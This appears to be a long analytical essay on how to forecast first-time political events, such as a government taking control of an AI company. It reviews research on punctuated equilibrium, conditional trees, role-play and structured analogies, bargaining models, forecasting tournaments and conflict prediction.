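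OpenAI's first pause in summer 2026 fits neither column well. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the break-in at Hugging Face had forced the company to pause its training, and he didn't make the pause conditional on what rivals did. After an incident like that, continuing may be the worse choice whatever anyone else does, and a two-week pause sets a company back much less than a long slowdown. A forecaster should therefore use one set of payoffs for a short pause after an incident and another for a lasting slowdown. Both sets are guesses about other people's preferences. Researchers have used role-play and other tests to see how well anyone can predict decisions of this kind.

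### Long calm, sudden change

The scale from 0 to 10 showed how a law can be out of reach one month and possible the next. The political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones argued in *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* (1993) that policy often stays much the same for long periods and then changes quickly. They called this punctuated equilibrium, a term from palaeontology, where it describes the same pattern in species.

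In their explanation, Congress and the president can deal with only a few subjects at once, so they leave most to specialists who broadly agree with one another. Small complaints have little effect. When an event or a campaign changes how people see a subject, politicians who had ignored it get involved, and policy may change a lot before attention shifts elsewhere. One of their examples is American nuclear power. A close group of officials, companies and members of Congress promoted it with little interference until critics persuaded the public that it was dangerous and took their case to the courts and other parts of government.

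Budgets provide a way to test the idea because governments set them every year. If policy responded smoothly to many small pressures, yearly percentage changes in spending should roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. In 2009 Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues reported that budgets in several Western democracies had far more tiny and very large changes than a normal distribution would produce, and fewer moderate ones. The pattern appeared in both presidential and parliamentary systems, although it was weaker in local governments.

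The shape of the distribution strongly affects how often large changes occur. Suppose a budget's yearly changes have a standard deviation of 10%. Under a normal distribution, a change of more than 40% in either direction happens about once in 16,000 years. Now suppose that nine years in ten are calm, with a standard deviation of 5%, and one in ten is turbulent, with a standard deviation of 28%. The overall standard deviation is still about 10%, but a change of more than 40% now happens about once in 65 years. Someone who had seen only calm years would have no reason to expect such a change.

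In Baumgartner and Jones's explanation, big decisions become much more likely while a subject has politicians' attention, which would mean their hazard rate isn't constant. The budget figures don't prove that the rate varies, because they measure how large changes are. Large changes could still arrive at random with the same probability every year.

If they are right, an average rate will nearly always be wrong. Suppose the yearly chance of government control is 1% in ordinary years and 40% in years when AI dominates politics, and that AI dominates politics in one year in twenty. The average is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 3%. That is about three times the chance in an ordinary year and about a thirteenth of the chance in a year when AI dominates. The theory gives little help in predicting when attention will turn to AI, and turning points are much easier to recognise afterwards, but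 a forecaster can often tell which kind of year she is in.

The 17.9% example already includes a simple version of this, because the government is six times as likely to seek control after an incident as without one. If a serious incident happened and nothing else changed, the total probability would rise to 1 − (0.85 × 0.90), or 23.5%. If the forecaster learned that no serious incident would happen before the deadline, it would fall to 12.25%.

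### Choosing what to watch

Most forecasts have many possible inputs, and forecasters need a way to decide which to focus on. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, tried a systematic approach between May 2022 and October 2023. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes how FRI used it on a much larger question, whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The paper defines extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

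A conditional tree starts with the probability of the final outcome, then branches on whether earlier events happen. The researchers built their tree in stages.

1. They interviewed 21 experts, most of them specialists in AI risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events, usually by 2030, 2050 and 2070, that would change it substantially. The events had to have at least a 10% chance of happening.
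2. They turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria.
3. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute on each question, and the researchers used these quick answers, along with rankings by colleagues who knew the experts' views, to choose a shorter list.
4. The superforecasters then spent about 20 minutes on each remaining question, and 11 experts answered a random selection. For every event, they estimated its probability and the probability of extinction if it happened.

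The researchers ranked the questions by value of information, which measures how much a person expects the answer to change their forecast. A question scores well if its event is both reasonably likely and would change the forecast a lot. They reported the score as the average share of uncertainty about the final outcome that the answer would remove.

One measure of the uncertainty in a probability *p* is its entropy, −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*), which is 1 at 50% and 0 at 0% or 100%. In the government example, the original estimate of 17.9% has an entropy of 0.6773. The entropy is 0.7866 at 23.5%, the estimate after an incident, and 0.5365 at 12.25%, the estimate without one. An incident is as likely as not, so the average is 0.6616. Learning whether an incident will happen therefore removes, on average, (0.6773 − 0.6616)/0.6773, or 2.3%, of the uncertainty.

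That is a small share for something that looks so relevant, but learning about a more dramatic event can remove even less uncertainty. Suppose a law ordering a takeover would raise the chance of government control to 90%, but has only a 0.5% chance of passing. Learning whether it will pass removes just 1.3% of the uncertainty, because it almost certainly won't.

Scores in the FRI study were low too. For the superforecasters, the most informative question was whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths and governments would respond ineffectually. It removed 6.3% of the uncertainty on average. The second best, at 3.6%, asked whether by 2030 AI systems would keep a substantial number of people from voting, travelling or using their money, among other things. The best of ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold scored 0.28%. Among questions due to resolve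 by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones.

The experts' average probability of extinction was 16.8%, and the superforecasters' was 0.25%. Yet both groups ranked the question about voting, travel and money first among those for 2030. The superforecasters said that a yes would make extinction about 13 times as likely, and the experts said about twice as likely. The experts put more weight than the superforecasters on whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI (making its goals match people's intentions).

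These rankings are fragile. McCaslin and colleagues note that one person's very strong opinion helped push several questions to the top, and that each question barely changed at least one person's view. The quick screening didn't work well for the experts either. As a check, the researchers included one question chosen at random from the bottom half of the list, and the experts ranked it second among those for 2030. The comparison with popular questions is also slightly unfair, because nobody wrote those to be informative about extinction.

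For government control, the method would mean asking people who do and don't expect a takeover which events before 2029 would change their minds. The answers would show both groups what to watch, which an average of their forecasts wouldn't. The study's survey also included a check anyone can use. The probability of the final outcome can't be lower than the probability of an earlier event multiplied by the probability of the outcome given that event. For example, someone who gives an incident a 50% chance, and government control a 23.5% chance if the incident happens, can't put the overall chance of government control below 11.75%.

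The scores measure how far forecasters expect to change their minds. FRI plans to compare this with how far they actually change them when the questions begin to resolve in 2030. If Yudkowsky is right that imagined surprises move people less than real ones, some of these events will change the forecasters' minds more than they predicted.

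## How well can people predict what organisations in conflict will decide?

Structural reasoning depends on guesses about how the people involved will act. Kesten Green, a forecasting researcher, and J. Scott Armstrong, a Wharton professor, tested how accurate such guesses are. They gave people short descriptions of real disputes, most of them disguised, and asked what the parties had decided.

Green (2002), in *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations*, describes a case that suggests role-playing can help predict such decisions. In 1999 the electricity company Contact Energy wanted to know how its rivals would behave in a newly divided New Zealand market. Its executives role-played the rivals' managers, but ignored the result because it was so unlike what they expected. One of Contact's managers later said that events had matched the role-play, at some cost to the company.

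### Acting out a dispute

Green's first study used six disputes, including a strike threat by American football players, a nurses' pay claim and an occupation of a gallery by artists who wanted government money. Participants chose the likeliest decision from a list of three to six. He compared three methods:

- **Unaided judgment.** People with no special knowledge, mostly students, read the description and chose.
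- **Game theory.** Green wrote to 558 game theorists, and 21 of them made forecasts.
- **Role-play.** Each student in a group received one role, such as union negotiator or manager. The group then acted out the dispute until it reached a decision or ran out of time, and that decision counted as its forecast.

Guessing at random would have been right 27% of the time. Unaided judgment was right in 28% of 207 forecasts, game theorists in 37% of 99, and role-play in 64% of 158. (All these percentages are averages across disputes, so each dispute counts equally.)

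In the one case that was unlike the other five, a drug company's board was deciding what to do about a product that harmed some of its users, and nobody in the role-play represented the users. Game theorists predicted the decision correctly 84% of the time and role-players 76%. Armstrong (2002), in *Assessing game theory, role playing, and unaided judgment*, argued that role-play suits disputes in which the parties interact, and recalculated the results without this case. The game theorists' accuracy fell to 28%, the same as chance, while role-play scored 61%. Green also left the case out of his later work. Excluding it is reasonable in a study of conflicts, but a laboratory's leaders deciding whether to halt a training run may resemble that board more than a union and an employer. For such a decision, the experiments give little reason to prefer role-play to a game theorist's analysis, though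 both did far better than unaided judgment (34%).

Some commentators suggested that game theorists would do better on other types of conflict. *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green, 2005) therefore added three disputes of kinds that game theorists had tried to forecast: an employee's complaint about her pay grade, a hostile takeover bid, and a confrontation between Iraq and Syria over the water of the Euphrates. Across the eight remaining disputes, random guesses would have been right 28% of the time. Students using their own judgment and game theorists were each right 31% of the time, and forecasts from role-play were right 62% of the time. Green and Armstrong had asked 77 people how accurate they expected the methods to be, and the median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-play.

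Green and Armstrong argue that disputes are hard to predict because the people in them react to one another many times, which is too complicated for an observer to work through mentally. *Role thinking* (Green and Armstrong, 2011) tested this by asking people to imagine themselves in each party's position without acting anything out. Naval postgraduate students predicted the decisions correctly 31% of the time and undergraduates 33%, against 60% for groups that acted out the same nine conflicts. Trying to see a dispute from the other side, which is common advice, added very little accuracy.

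Experience in managing conflicts didn't help specialists much in forecasting decisions. *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts* (Green and Armstrong, 2004) found that specialists using unaided judgment were right in 32% of forecasts. Those with under five years' experience were right in 36%, and those with more were right in 29%.

The same paper tested a remedy suggested by support theory, asking students in how many of a hundred similar situations each outcome would occur. Students who answered this way ranked the correct outcome first 33% of the time, as often as students who just picked one outcome. Over a third of the frequency answers added up to more than 100, as the theory would predict. The test measured only which outcome students ranked first, so it does not show whether the frequencies were better or worse calibrated than ordinary probabilities.

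### Structured analogies

Role-play takes a lot of people. A less demanding method is to draw systematically on what experts remember about similar cases. In *Structured analogies for forecasting*, Green and Armstrong (2007) divide this work between the experts and an administrator, who never asks the experts to weigh everything up themselves.

1. The administrator writes a short, neutral description of the dispute and lists the possible outcomes.
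2. The administrator recruits experts, preferably at least five, who are likely to know of similar cases.
3. Each expert describes as many similar cases as possible.
4. The expert notes similarities and differences, rates each case from 0 to 10 for similarity, and says which listed outcome is closest to what happened in it.
5. The administrator applies a rule fixed in advance. In the experiments, the forecast was the outcome of the case with the highest rating.

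An earlier version, Green and Armstrong's *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* (2004), includes a completed form for the takeover bid. The expert recalled a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank case matched "the takeover succeeds at about the offer price", so that became the forecast. The bidder, Alltel, actually bought only the target's mobile phone business, an outcome that matched the lowest-rated case. Only one of the 12 structured-analogy forecasts for this dispute was right.

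The method did better elsewhere. The table gives the percentage of correct forecasts for each dispute.

| Dispute | Chance | Students' judgment | Experts' judgment | Game theorists | Structured analogies | Role-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artists' occupation | 17 | 5 | 10 | 6 | 27 | 29 |
| Football players' pay | 25 | 13 | 18 | 29 | 57 | 60 |
| Supermarket deal | 33 | 15 | 38 | 23 | 50 | 75 |
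| Takeover bid | 25 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 40 |
| Steel investment | 33 | 35 | 36 | 22 | 38 | 59 |
| Employee's pay grade | 25 | 35 | 31 | 43 | 36 | 60 |
| Euphrates water | 33 | 51 | 50 | 75 | 92 | 90 |
| Nurses' pay | 33 | 64 | 73 | 50 | 57 | 82 |
| Average | 28 | 31 | 32 | 31 | 46 | 62 |

Experts who supplied two or more analogies were right 56% of the time, compared with 38% for those who supplied one. If they also had direct experience of the closest case, accuracy rose to 60%, but that figure comes from only 23 forecasts, about three per dispute.

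In 22 cases, experts made a forecast that contradicted their own analogies. Of those forecasts, 25% were correct, compared with 45% of the forecasts produced by applying the fixed rule to the same experts' analogies.

The average of 46% slightly overstates the accuracy to expect from asking experts to use analogies. It excludes 44 forecasts from experts who were asked to use analogies but couldn't think of any, which Green and Armstrong counted as unaided judgment. That is fair for comparing forecasts made with and without analogies, but someone deciding whether to try the method doesn't know in advance which experts will think of one. Including the 44 forecasts lowers the average to roughly 42%. Experts presumably fail to think of analogies most often for first-time events.

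The structured analogies method also lets the experts choose the comparison cases, so the reference class problem remains. Green and Armstrong later applied the method to what they called the "global warming alarm movement". In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, the statistician Gelman (2013) liked the general approach but found the execution "disturbingly flawed". Calling the subject an alarm invites comparisons with false alarms, so much of the forecast followed from the description.

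### How far to trust the experiments

Eight disputes is a small sample. Armstrong left out each of the original five in turn to check whether any single dispute was responsible for the result. Game theorists' accuracy stayed between 22% and 33%, and role-play's between 56% and 69%. Green noted that role-play beat the game theorists in all eight disputes. If the two methods were equally good, that would happen by luck about once in 256 times (1/2⁸).

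Luck is therefore a poor explanation for the ranking on these eight disputes, but the ranking may not hold for others. Green accepts that he can't show his cases were representative, and he may have favoured ones with plenty of available information. He also concedes that the game theorists don't seem to have built formal models, so he tested their judgment more than game theory itself.

Armstrong's check was hardly independent. His earlier experiments had supplied the role-play results for four of the first six disputes, and he had arranged for the journal to accept Green's paper if Green responded reasonably to reviewers. Both men asked supporters of game theory to repeat the work. Green's reply to commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict* (2002), maintained that their concerns didn't threaten his conclusion but agreed that such a replication would be valuable.

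Participants might also have recognised the disputes, so the researchers asked them about this and dropped the forecasts of people who identified a case, including eight in the analogy study. Some people may have half-remembered an outcome without realising it, but this is unlikely to have mattered much, since people using unaided judgment could have done so too and still scored close to chance.

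A bigger problem here is that participants chose from a list of outcomes. For six of the eight disputes, the researchers wrote the list after the dispute had ended, so they could make sure it included the real outcome. Someone forecasting a first-time event has to write the list beforehand and may leave out what actually happens, as people did with the fault trees.

*Assessing probabilistic forecasts about particular situations* (Green, 2008) compared forecasts that pick one outcome with forecasts that give probabilities, and found that the probabilities were no more skilful. But Green used a score based on absolute error, which he thought matched decision-makers' interests better than one based on the Brier score. Absolute error rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% has an expected error of 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42, while a forecast of 100% has an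 expected error of only 0.30. A forecaster who reported honest probabilities would score worse on average than one who rounded them to certainty, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether probabilities are worth having.

Role-play can produce a probability if enough groups act out the same situation. In Armstrong's example, a forecasters' institute negotiated journal royalties with the publisher John Wiley. Unaided judgment gave a 12% chance that the contract would be cancelled, and role-play gave 42%. The contract was cancelled, so the Brier score was 0.77 for unaided judgment and 0.34 for role-play.

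The share of groups that choose an outcome is still only a rough guide to its probability. On average 62% of groups chose the right outcome, but the most common choice was right in seven of the eight disputes, which suggests that it deserved more confidence than its share implied. Eight disputes are too few to work out a correction. The share is also uncertain when there are few groups. If six of ten groups playing a laboratory's leaders after a serious security incident decide to pause training, the share of all such groups that would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%.

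That rate would also apply only after such an incident, so role-play could supply just one of the conditional probabilities in a chain.

### Bueno de Mesquita's bargaining model

The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita uses a computer model instead of role-players. Experts supply three numbers for each person or group that can influence a decision: where its preferred outcome falls on a scale, how much power it has, and how much it cares about this issue compared with others (its salience). The experts don't have to predict the result themselves.

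The invented figures below concern how many weeks a laboratory will pause training after an incident. Each actor's weight is its power multiplied by its salience.

| Actor | Preferred pause (weeks) | Power | Salience | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors | 0 | 50 | 40% | 20 |
| Product managers | 2 | 40 | 90% | 36 |
| Chief executive | 4 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| Government officials | 8 | 80 | 30% | 24 |
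| Safety researchers | 12 | 30 | 100% | 30 |

The weights total 160. Added in order from the shortest pause, they pass 80 at the chief executive, so the weighted median is four weeks, which is the starting forecast. The model then simulates rounds of bargaining, in which each actor compares what it could gain by pressing another to move with what it could lose if the attempt failed. The chance of success depends on how much support each side would get from the other actors. Actors under credible pressure change position, and the rounds continue until positions are unlikely to change much more.

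A small error in the inputs can change the prediction a lot. If the officials' salience rises from 30% to 90%, the median is still four weeks, but at 100% it is eight. An expert could easily be wrong by ten points about how much officials care. A forecaster could rerun the model with many plausible inputs and use the share of runs in which the pause lasts at least, say, two weeks as a probability. That probability would leave out the chance that the model itself is wrong.

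Bueno de Mesquita's best-known success is a forecast published in 1984 that Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani would become Iran's leaders after Ayatollah Khomeini, as they did in 1989. His model is usually said to be right about 90% of the time, a figure that comes from the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Stanley Feder, who worked on the agency's use of the model, gave that figure in 1995, but he also reported that the agency's traditional analysis was right about as often. He thought the model's advantage was precision, since it predicted the exact outcome about twice as often as traditional analysis did.

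An accuracy rate of 90% means little unless we know how hard the questions were. If nine in ten policies would have stayed the same, always predicting no change would have been just as accurate. Many of the forecasts were classified or made for paying clients, so outsiders can't count the failures or check how closely a result had to match the forecast to count as correct. Assessing the model also requires separating its contribution from that of the experts, who may already have known roughly where the decision was heading.

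Robert Thomson and colleagues made a more open comparison in *The European Union Decides* (2006). They collected experts' estimates of positions, power and salience on 162 disputed issues in EU decisions and tested several models against the outcomes. A simple weighted average of the positions predicted the outcomes at least as accurately as far more elaborate bargaining models. (In the example above, that average is 5.2 weeks.) Bueno de Mesquita responded in 2011 with a new model that beat its competitors in most of his tests on European data. The outcomes were already known, so these tests are less convincing than forecasts published in advance. A forecaster without his software can still calculate a weighted average from the same three inputs, probably with little loss of accuracy.

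### Games and language models

Unlike Green's role-plays, games about future AI crises have no real outcomes to compare with. In *Intelligence Rising*, for example, players act as governments and AI companies while AI systems grow more capable over several rounds. Its organisers reported in 2024 that, across 43 games, races between companies and states recurred, players struggled to keep the international agreements they made, and unexpected crises changed the course of the game.

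Such games are a good way to find possibilities that forecasters have missed. A player acting as a president may think of an option nobody had listed, and another player's reaction may show why it would fail. But if the government took over a laboratory in 15 of 43 games, 35% would not be a sensible forecast, because the designers decide which crises occur and which moves the rules allow, and players may try drastic moves when a game has no real consequences. Players' choices could still help answer a narrower question, such as whether officials would try to negotiate before using legal powers.

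With language models, researchers can run such games hundreds of times, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove any bias in the design or the models. In 2026 Kenneth Payne of King's College London had language models play the leaders of nuclear-armed states in 21 simulated crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in 95% of them. No state has used a nuclear weapon in a real crisis since 1945, so that percentage can't serve as a base rate.

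In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the responses of language models and teams drawn from 214 national security experts to a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The responses were broadly similar but differed significantly in the particular actions chosen. Even perfect agreement would have shown only that the models could imitate people playing a game, not that they could predict what governments would decide in a real crisis.

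A few studies measure accuracy against real decisions. In 2025 Maximilian Kreutner and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of members of the European Parliament and had them predict how each would vote. The predictions had a weighted F1 score of about 0.79, on a scale where 1 means no errors. That is respectable, but legislators vote often and usually with their party, so there are plenty of precedents. The result is much weaker evidence of how well anyone could predict whether a president would take control of an AI company for the first time.

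Testing language models on past decisions is also risky, because the outcomes may be in their training data. Changing the names, as Green did, may not prevent a model trained on much of the internet from identifying a dispute. A fairer test would repeat his experiments with disputes that are resolved after the models' training data ends, and record the forecasts before anyone knows the results.

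## How accurate are tournaments and markets on first-time events?

Tournaments and prediction markets collect forecasts before anyone knows the outcome, so nobody can score well by remembering what happened. Their overall accuracy is still weak evidence of how well they predict first-time events, because such events seldom happen and a forecaster can look accurate by always predicting that they won't.

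Suppose a tournament asks about 100 first-time events and three of them happen. Someone who forecasts 0% every time gets an average Brier score of 0.03, which looks excellent. Forecasting 3% every time is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.029, hardly any better. Giving 50% to the three that happen and 3% to the other 97 scores about 0.008. Nearly all the possible improvement comes from picking out the few likely cases, so a useful test has to compare forecasters with a rule that always predicts no change.

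### Forecasts that took 25 years to resolve

In the closest direct test, which ran from 1988 to 2022, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues scored old forecasts about which countries would become nuclear powers and which borders would change (*Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*).

Thirteen people took part in 1988 and 34 in a second round in 1997. In each round, they estimated how likely each of 21 countries was to declare that it had nuclear weapons, and to back this up with a verifiable test explosion, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers chose countries that had a weapons programme, had abandoned one, or could plausibly build a bomb, and left out places like Iceland. In 1997 participants also answered 40 questions about whether a region would secede or a boundary between two states would move.

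Fifteen participants (4 in 1988 and 11 in 1997) counted as nuclear specialists because they had worked on nuclear weapons, strategy or proliferation. Nine counted as specialists in borders and secession. The rest were highly educated generalists. Participants spent about a minute on each country and chose from 11 probabilities, in steps of 10 points from 0% to 100%. Anyone who thought a chance was closer to zero than to 10% had to round down, and 65% of answers were zero.

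Three countries changed their nuclear status. India and Pakistan tested weapons in 1998, and North Korea in 2006. India had exploded a device in 1974 without declaring itself a nuclear power, so its question was about a change of policy. Pakistan and North Korea appeared in both rounds, so the three countries account for 5 of the 42 cases, a base rate of 12% over 25 years. For borders, the base rate was 9 out of 40, or 23%.

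The table gives average Brier scores for people and for two simple rules. "No change" means forecasting 0% for everything. "Base rate" means forecasting, for every case, the share of events that ended up happening, which nobody could have known at the time.

| Questions | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear status, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
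| Nuclear status, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear status, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both groups beat both rules on everything except nuclear status over five years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but had no advantage on borders.

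The nuclear specialists were only slightly better calibrated than the generalists, and their advantage came from separating likely cases from unlikely ones. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average of 72% to the countries that became declared nuclear powers and 9% to those that didn't, while generalists gave 52% and 13%. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists.

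One participant wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were close to declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. Tetlock and his co-authors suggest that specialists had more knowledge to draw on when forecasting nuclear proliferation, because bomb engineering is much better understood than the causes of secession. A weapons programme also takes years and leaves evidence, while a few executives can make a decision about AI in a week, leaving specialists much less evidence to use.

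The study has serious limits, most of which Tetlock and colleagues point out. They chose slow-moving subjects to give forecasters a fair chance, and the samples were small. The specialists' advantage also depends heavily on three countries. The researchers found that it would have grown slightly if Iran had acquired a bomb by 2022, but that is only one of many alternative histories. A first declared weapon was new for each country, but several others had already built one. The study therefore tested whether people could tell which country would be next, which is easier than foreseeing the first case of its kind.

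The 1997 round included one event with almost no precedent, the use of a nuclear weapon in combat. Nuclear specialists gave it an average of 5% within ten years and 11% within 25, while the other participants gave it 13% and 18%. It didn't happen, so the specialists scored better. If it had happened in the first ten years, their average Brier score would have been worse, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. With only one outcome to score, the group that gave the lower probability does better whenever the event doesn't happen, whatever the real risk was.

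### Training, updating and the status quo

The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock ran with the psychologist Barbara Mellers and others, supplied the forecasts for the rounding study described earlier. Some participants took a short course that taught them, among other things, to look for comparison classes, update when new evidence arrived and review their mistakes. Tetlock and colleagues estimated that training improved accuracy by 8% to 12%, and that selecting superforecasters improved it by 25% to 40%. Both estimates come from short-range questions, most of which were not about first-time events.

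Pavel Atanasov and colleagues found in *Small Steps to Accuracy* (2020) that the project's best forecasters changed their estimates often and by small amounts. For an event that hasn't happened, many of those changes should be downwards. Someone who gives an event a 10% chance of happening during a year, with a constant hazard rate, should be at about 5% by the end of June if there has been no relevant news. Small steps work well when evidence builds up gradually, but they will still leave the forecast low just before a decision that no outsider expected.

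Forecasters also overestimated the chance of change. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner describe an experiment in which Mellers asked how likely it was that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would fall. Ordinary forecasters gave it 40% within three months and 41% within six. At a constant hazard rate, 40% over three months implies 64% over six, so they seem to have judged how shaky the government looked and ignored the deadline. Superforecasters gave 15% and 24%, and their six-month figure was close to the 28% that a constant rate implies. Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

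The long-range study found a milder form of the same mistake. Participants raised their estimates for longer periods, but usually by less than the arithmetic required. Their average forecasts were about two percentage points too high for nuclear weapons and about two points too low for borders. Forecasters therefore can't correct the problem by always adjusting their estimates in the same direction, whether towards the status quo or away from it.

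### Why the usual methods might fail

Goodwin and Wright (2010) argue in *The limits of forecasting methods in anticipating rare events* that all the usual forecasting methods have fundamental weaknesses when the event is rare and important.

Some of their reasons concern the evidence. A reference class for a rare event is small and contains only past events, so it probably leaves out the most extreme cases and may be out of date. A statistical model fitted to ordinary cases can be wildly wrong about unusual ones. They cite Taleb's example of the October 1987 stock market crash, a fall of 20 standard deviations. If price changes followed a normal distribution, a fall that large would not be expected even once in several billion lifetimes of the universe.

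The other reasons concern the experts making the forecasts. They may defend a favourite causal theory, or look at a problem only in the way their profession usually does. Goodwin and Wright particularly emphasise the lack of feedback. Weather forecasters are well calibrated partly because they learn every day whether it rained, whereas someone who assesses the risk of a nuclear accident may never find out whether their estimates were any good.

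Small probabilities are hard to check even when the outcomes are known. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 5% to each of 100 independent events, there is about a 12% chance that two or fewer will happen. Anyone who saw only two of the events happen might wrongly conclude that the forecaster should have said 2%.

Methods that combine several people's judgments solve only part of the problem of forecasting first-time events. In the Delphi method, members of a panel give anonymous forecasts, see each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Seeing the reasons behind other people's forecasts seems to help, but Goodwin and Wright note that most panels exchange only numbers. Traders in prediction markets aren't shown each other's reasons, and someone has to think of an event before a market can offer a contract on it. Structured analogies may direct attention towards the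 kinds of event that have already happened.

Goodwin and Wright also discuss scenario planning, in which managers write detailed stories about possible futures without assigning them probabilities. One of them ran such an exercise at a large European bank shortly before the American sub-prime mortgage crisis. The directors showed no sign of seeing the crisis coming, and the bank was considering lending more to risky borrowers.

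These are good reasons for caution, but they don't establish that forecasting rare events is hopeless. Goodwin and Wright state that experts in Tetlock's earlier research did worse than chance, a reading that Tetlock and colleagues reject. Those experts had trouble beating forecasts that simply extended base rates, which is a much harder standard than chance. The nuclear specialists also had few past cases and little feedback, and they did well.

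Goodwin and Wright recommend that organisations protect themselves against surprises, for example by keeping spare capacity and choosing plans they can reverse. This is sensible whatever the forecast, but organisations still need some idea of how likely a surprise is to decide how much to spend on protection.

### The persuasion tournament

FRI, the institute that built the conditional tree, ran a newer test from June to October 2022. In its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 superforecasters and specialists forecast threats to humanity and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved.

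According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters and specialists were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule.

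One question did resolve with a first-time event, when AI systems achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% probability and specialists 8.6%. On this question alone, their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, where 0 is best and 1 is worst. Both groups did badly, though the specialists did slightly better.

That event was a technical achievement, and most of the resolved questions were also about technology or weapons, so the results are poor evidence of how well either group forecasts decisions by governments and companies. FRI also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the resolved questions and their views about long-term risks.

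### Questions about institutions

The Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) later project includes more direct questions about policy. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 specialists from industry, universities and policy organisations who answer questions about AI every month. The survey reported in FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and included a question about when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds.

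The median specialist gave a 25% chance of this by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. Superforecasters also gave 50% by 2030. The specialists' figures are consistent with each other, since they imply similar hazard rates of about 18% a year between 2028 and 2030 and 16% a year between 2030 and 2034.

On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered that no foreign national should have access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The survey's median forecast date for a government restriction was 2030. The order didn't count, because the question covered only restrictions on a model's *initial* release and these models were already out. Someone who had expected drastic government action soon therefore got no credit, despite being roughly right.

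The participants' reasons for their forecasts may be more useful than the median. Those who expected an early restriction pointed to Anthropic's decision to withhold a model called Mythos, and to European regulatory powers due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a late one argued that governments wouldn't need to act if companies restrained themselves, and that they usually regulate how people use a product after it comes out. Although the June order came early, it fits the second group's view of how governments act.

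A larger set of institutional questions comes from Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy. In December 2025 it launched 39 questions on Metaculus about possible threats to democracy in 2025–2026, and asked them again for 2027–2028. They cover events such as mass pardons of the president's associates and orders to ignore a court ruling. Only some of the questions are about first-time events.

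Bright Line Watch's *A Partial Democratic Rebound?* (2026) reports that 11 of 37 events for the first period had occurred by August 2026. Four had happened before the launch. Of the other seven, five were the events that Metaculus forecasters had rated most likely, which is a good sign that they could tell likely events from unlikely ones. They had given the other two probabilities of 13% and 7%. The remaining questions stay open until the end of 2026, so it is too early to judge calibration.

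In both misses, the event had already happened while forecasters were still calling it unlikely. In one, a government department gave a contract worth over $100 million to a company that had donated $1 million to a group linked to the president. In the other, a former vice admiral began a campaign for Congress less than six months after leaving active duty. The forecasters apparently hadn't noticed that something in the news met the resolution criteria. This mistake is especially likely with first-time events, because nobody has a settled idea of what one will look like.

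### First outbreaks of conflict

Research on armed conflict can separate first-time events from repeats because records cover nearly every country for decades. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh did this in *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (2022). Countries that have recently had a conflict often have another, so a model can predict many outbreaks from a country's history alone. The hard problem is predicting an outbreak in a country that has been peaceful for years, where its history is of little help.

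An overall score can hide this weakness. Suppose nine in ten outbreaks are repeats, and a model gives warning of 90% of the repeats but only 20% of the first outbreaks. It gives warning of 83% of all outbreaks, which sounds impressive, although it misses four-fifths of the new ones. (These figures are invented.)

Mueller and Rauh looked for signals that don't depend on past violence. They used a computer model to sort more than four million newspaper articles into topics, such as the economy or the military, and measured how coverage of each country changed. They then trained a second model to identify which changes tended to come before conflict. The news provided useful warning of outbreaks in peaceful countries, where the record of past conflict was least informative.

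A warning system that predicts 80% of outbreaks and gives a false warning in only 10% of peaceful cases is good, but it still produces many false alarms when outbreaks are rare.

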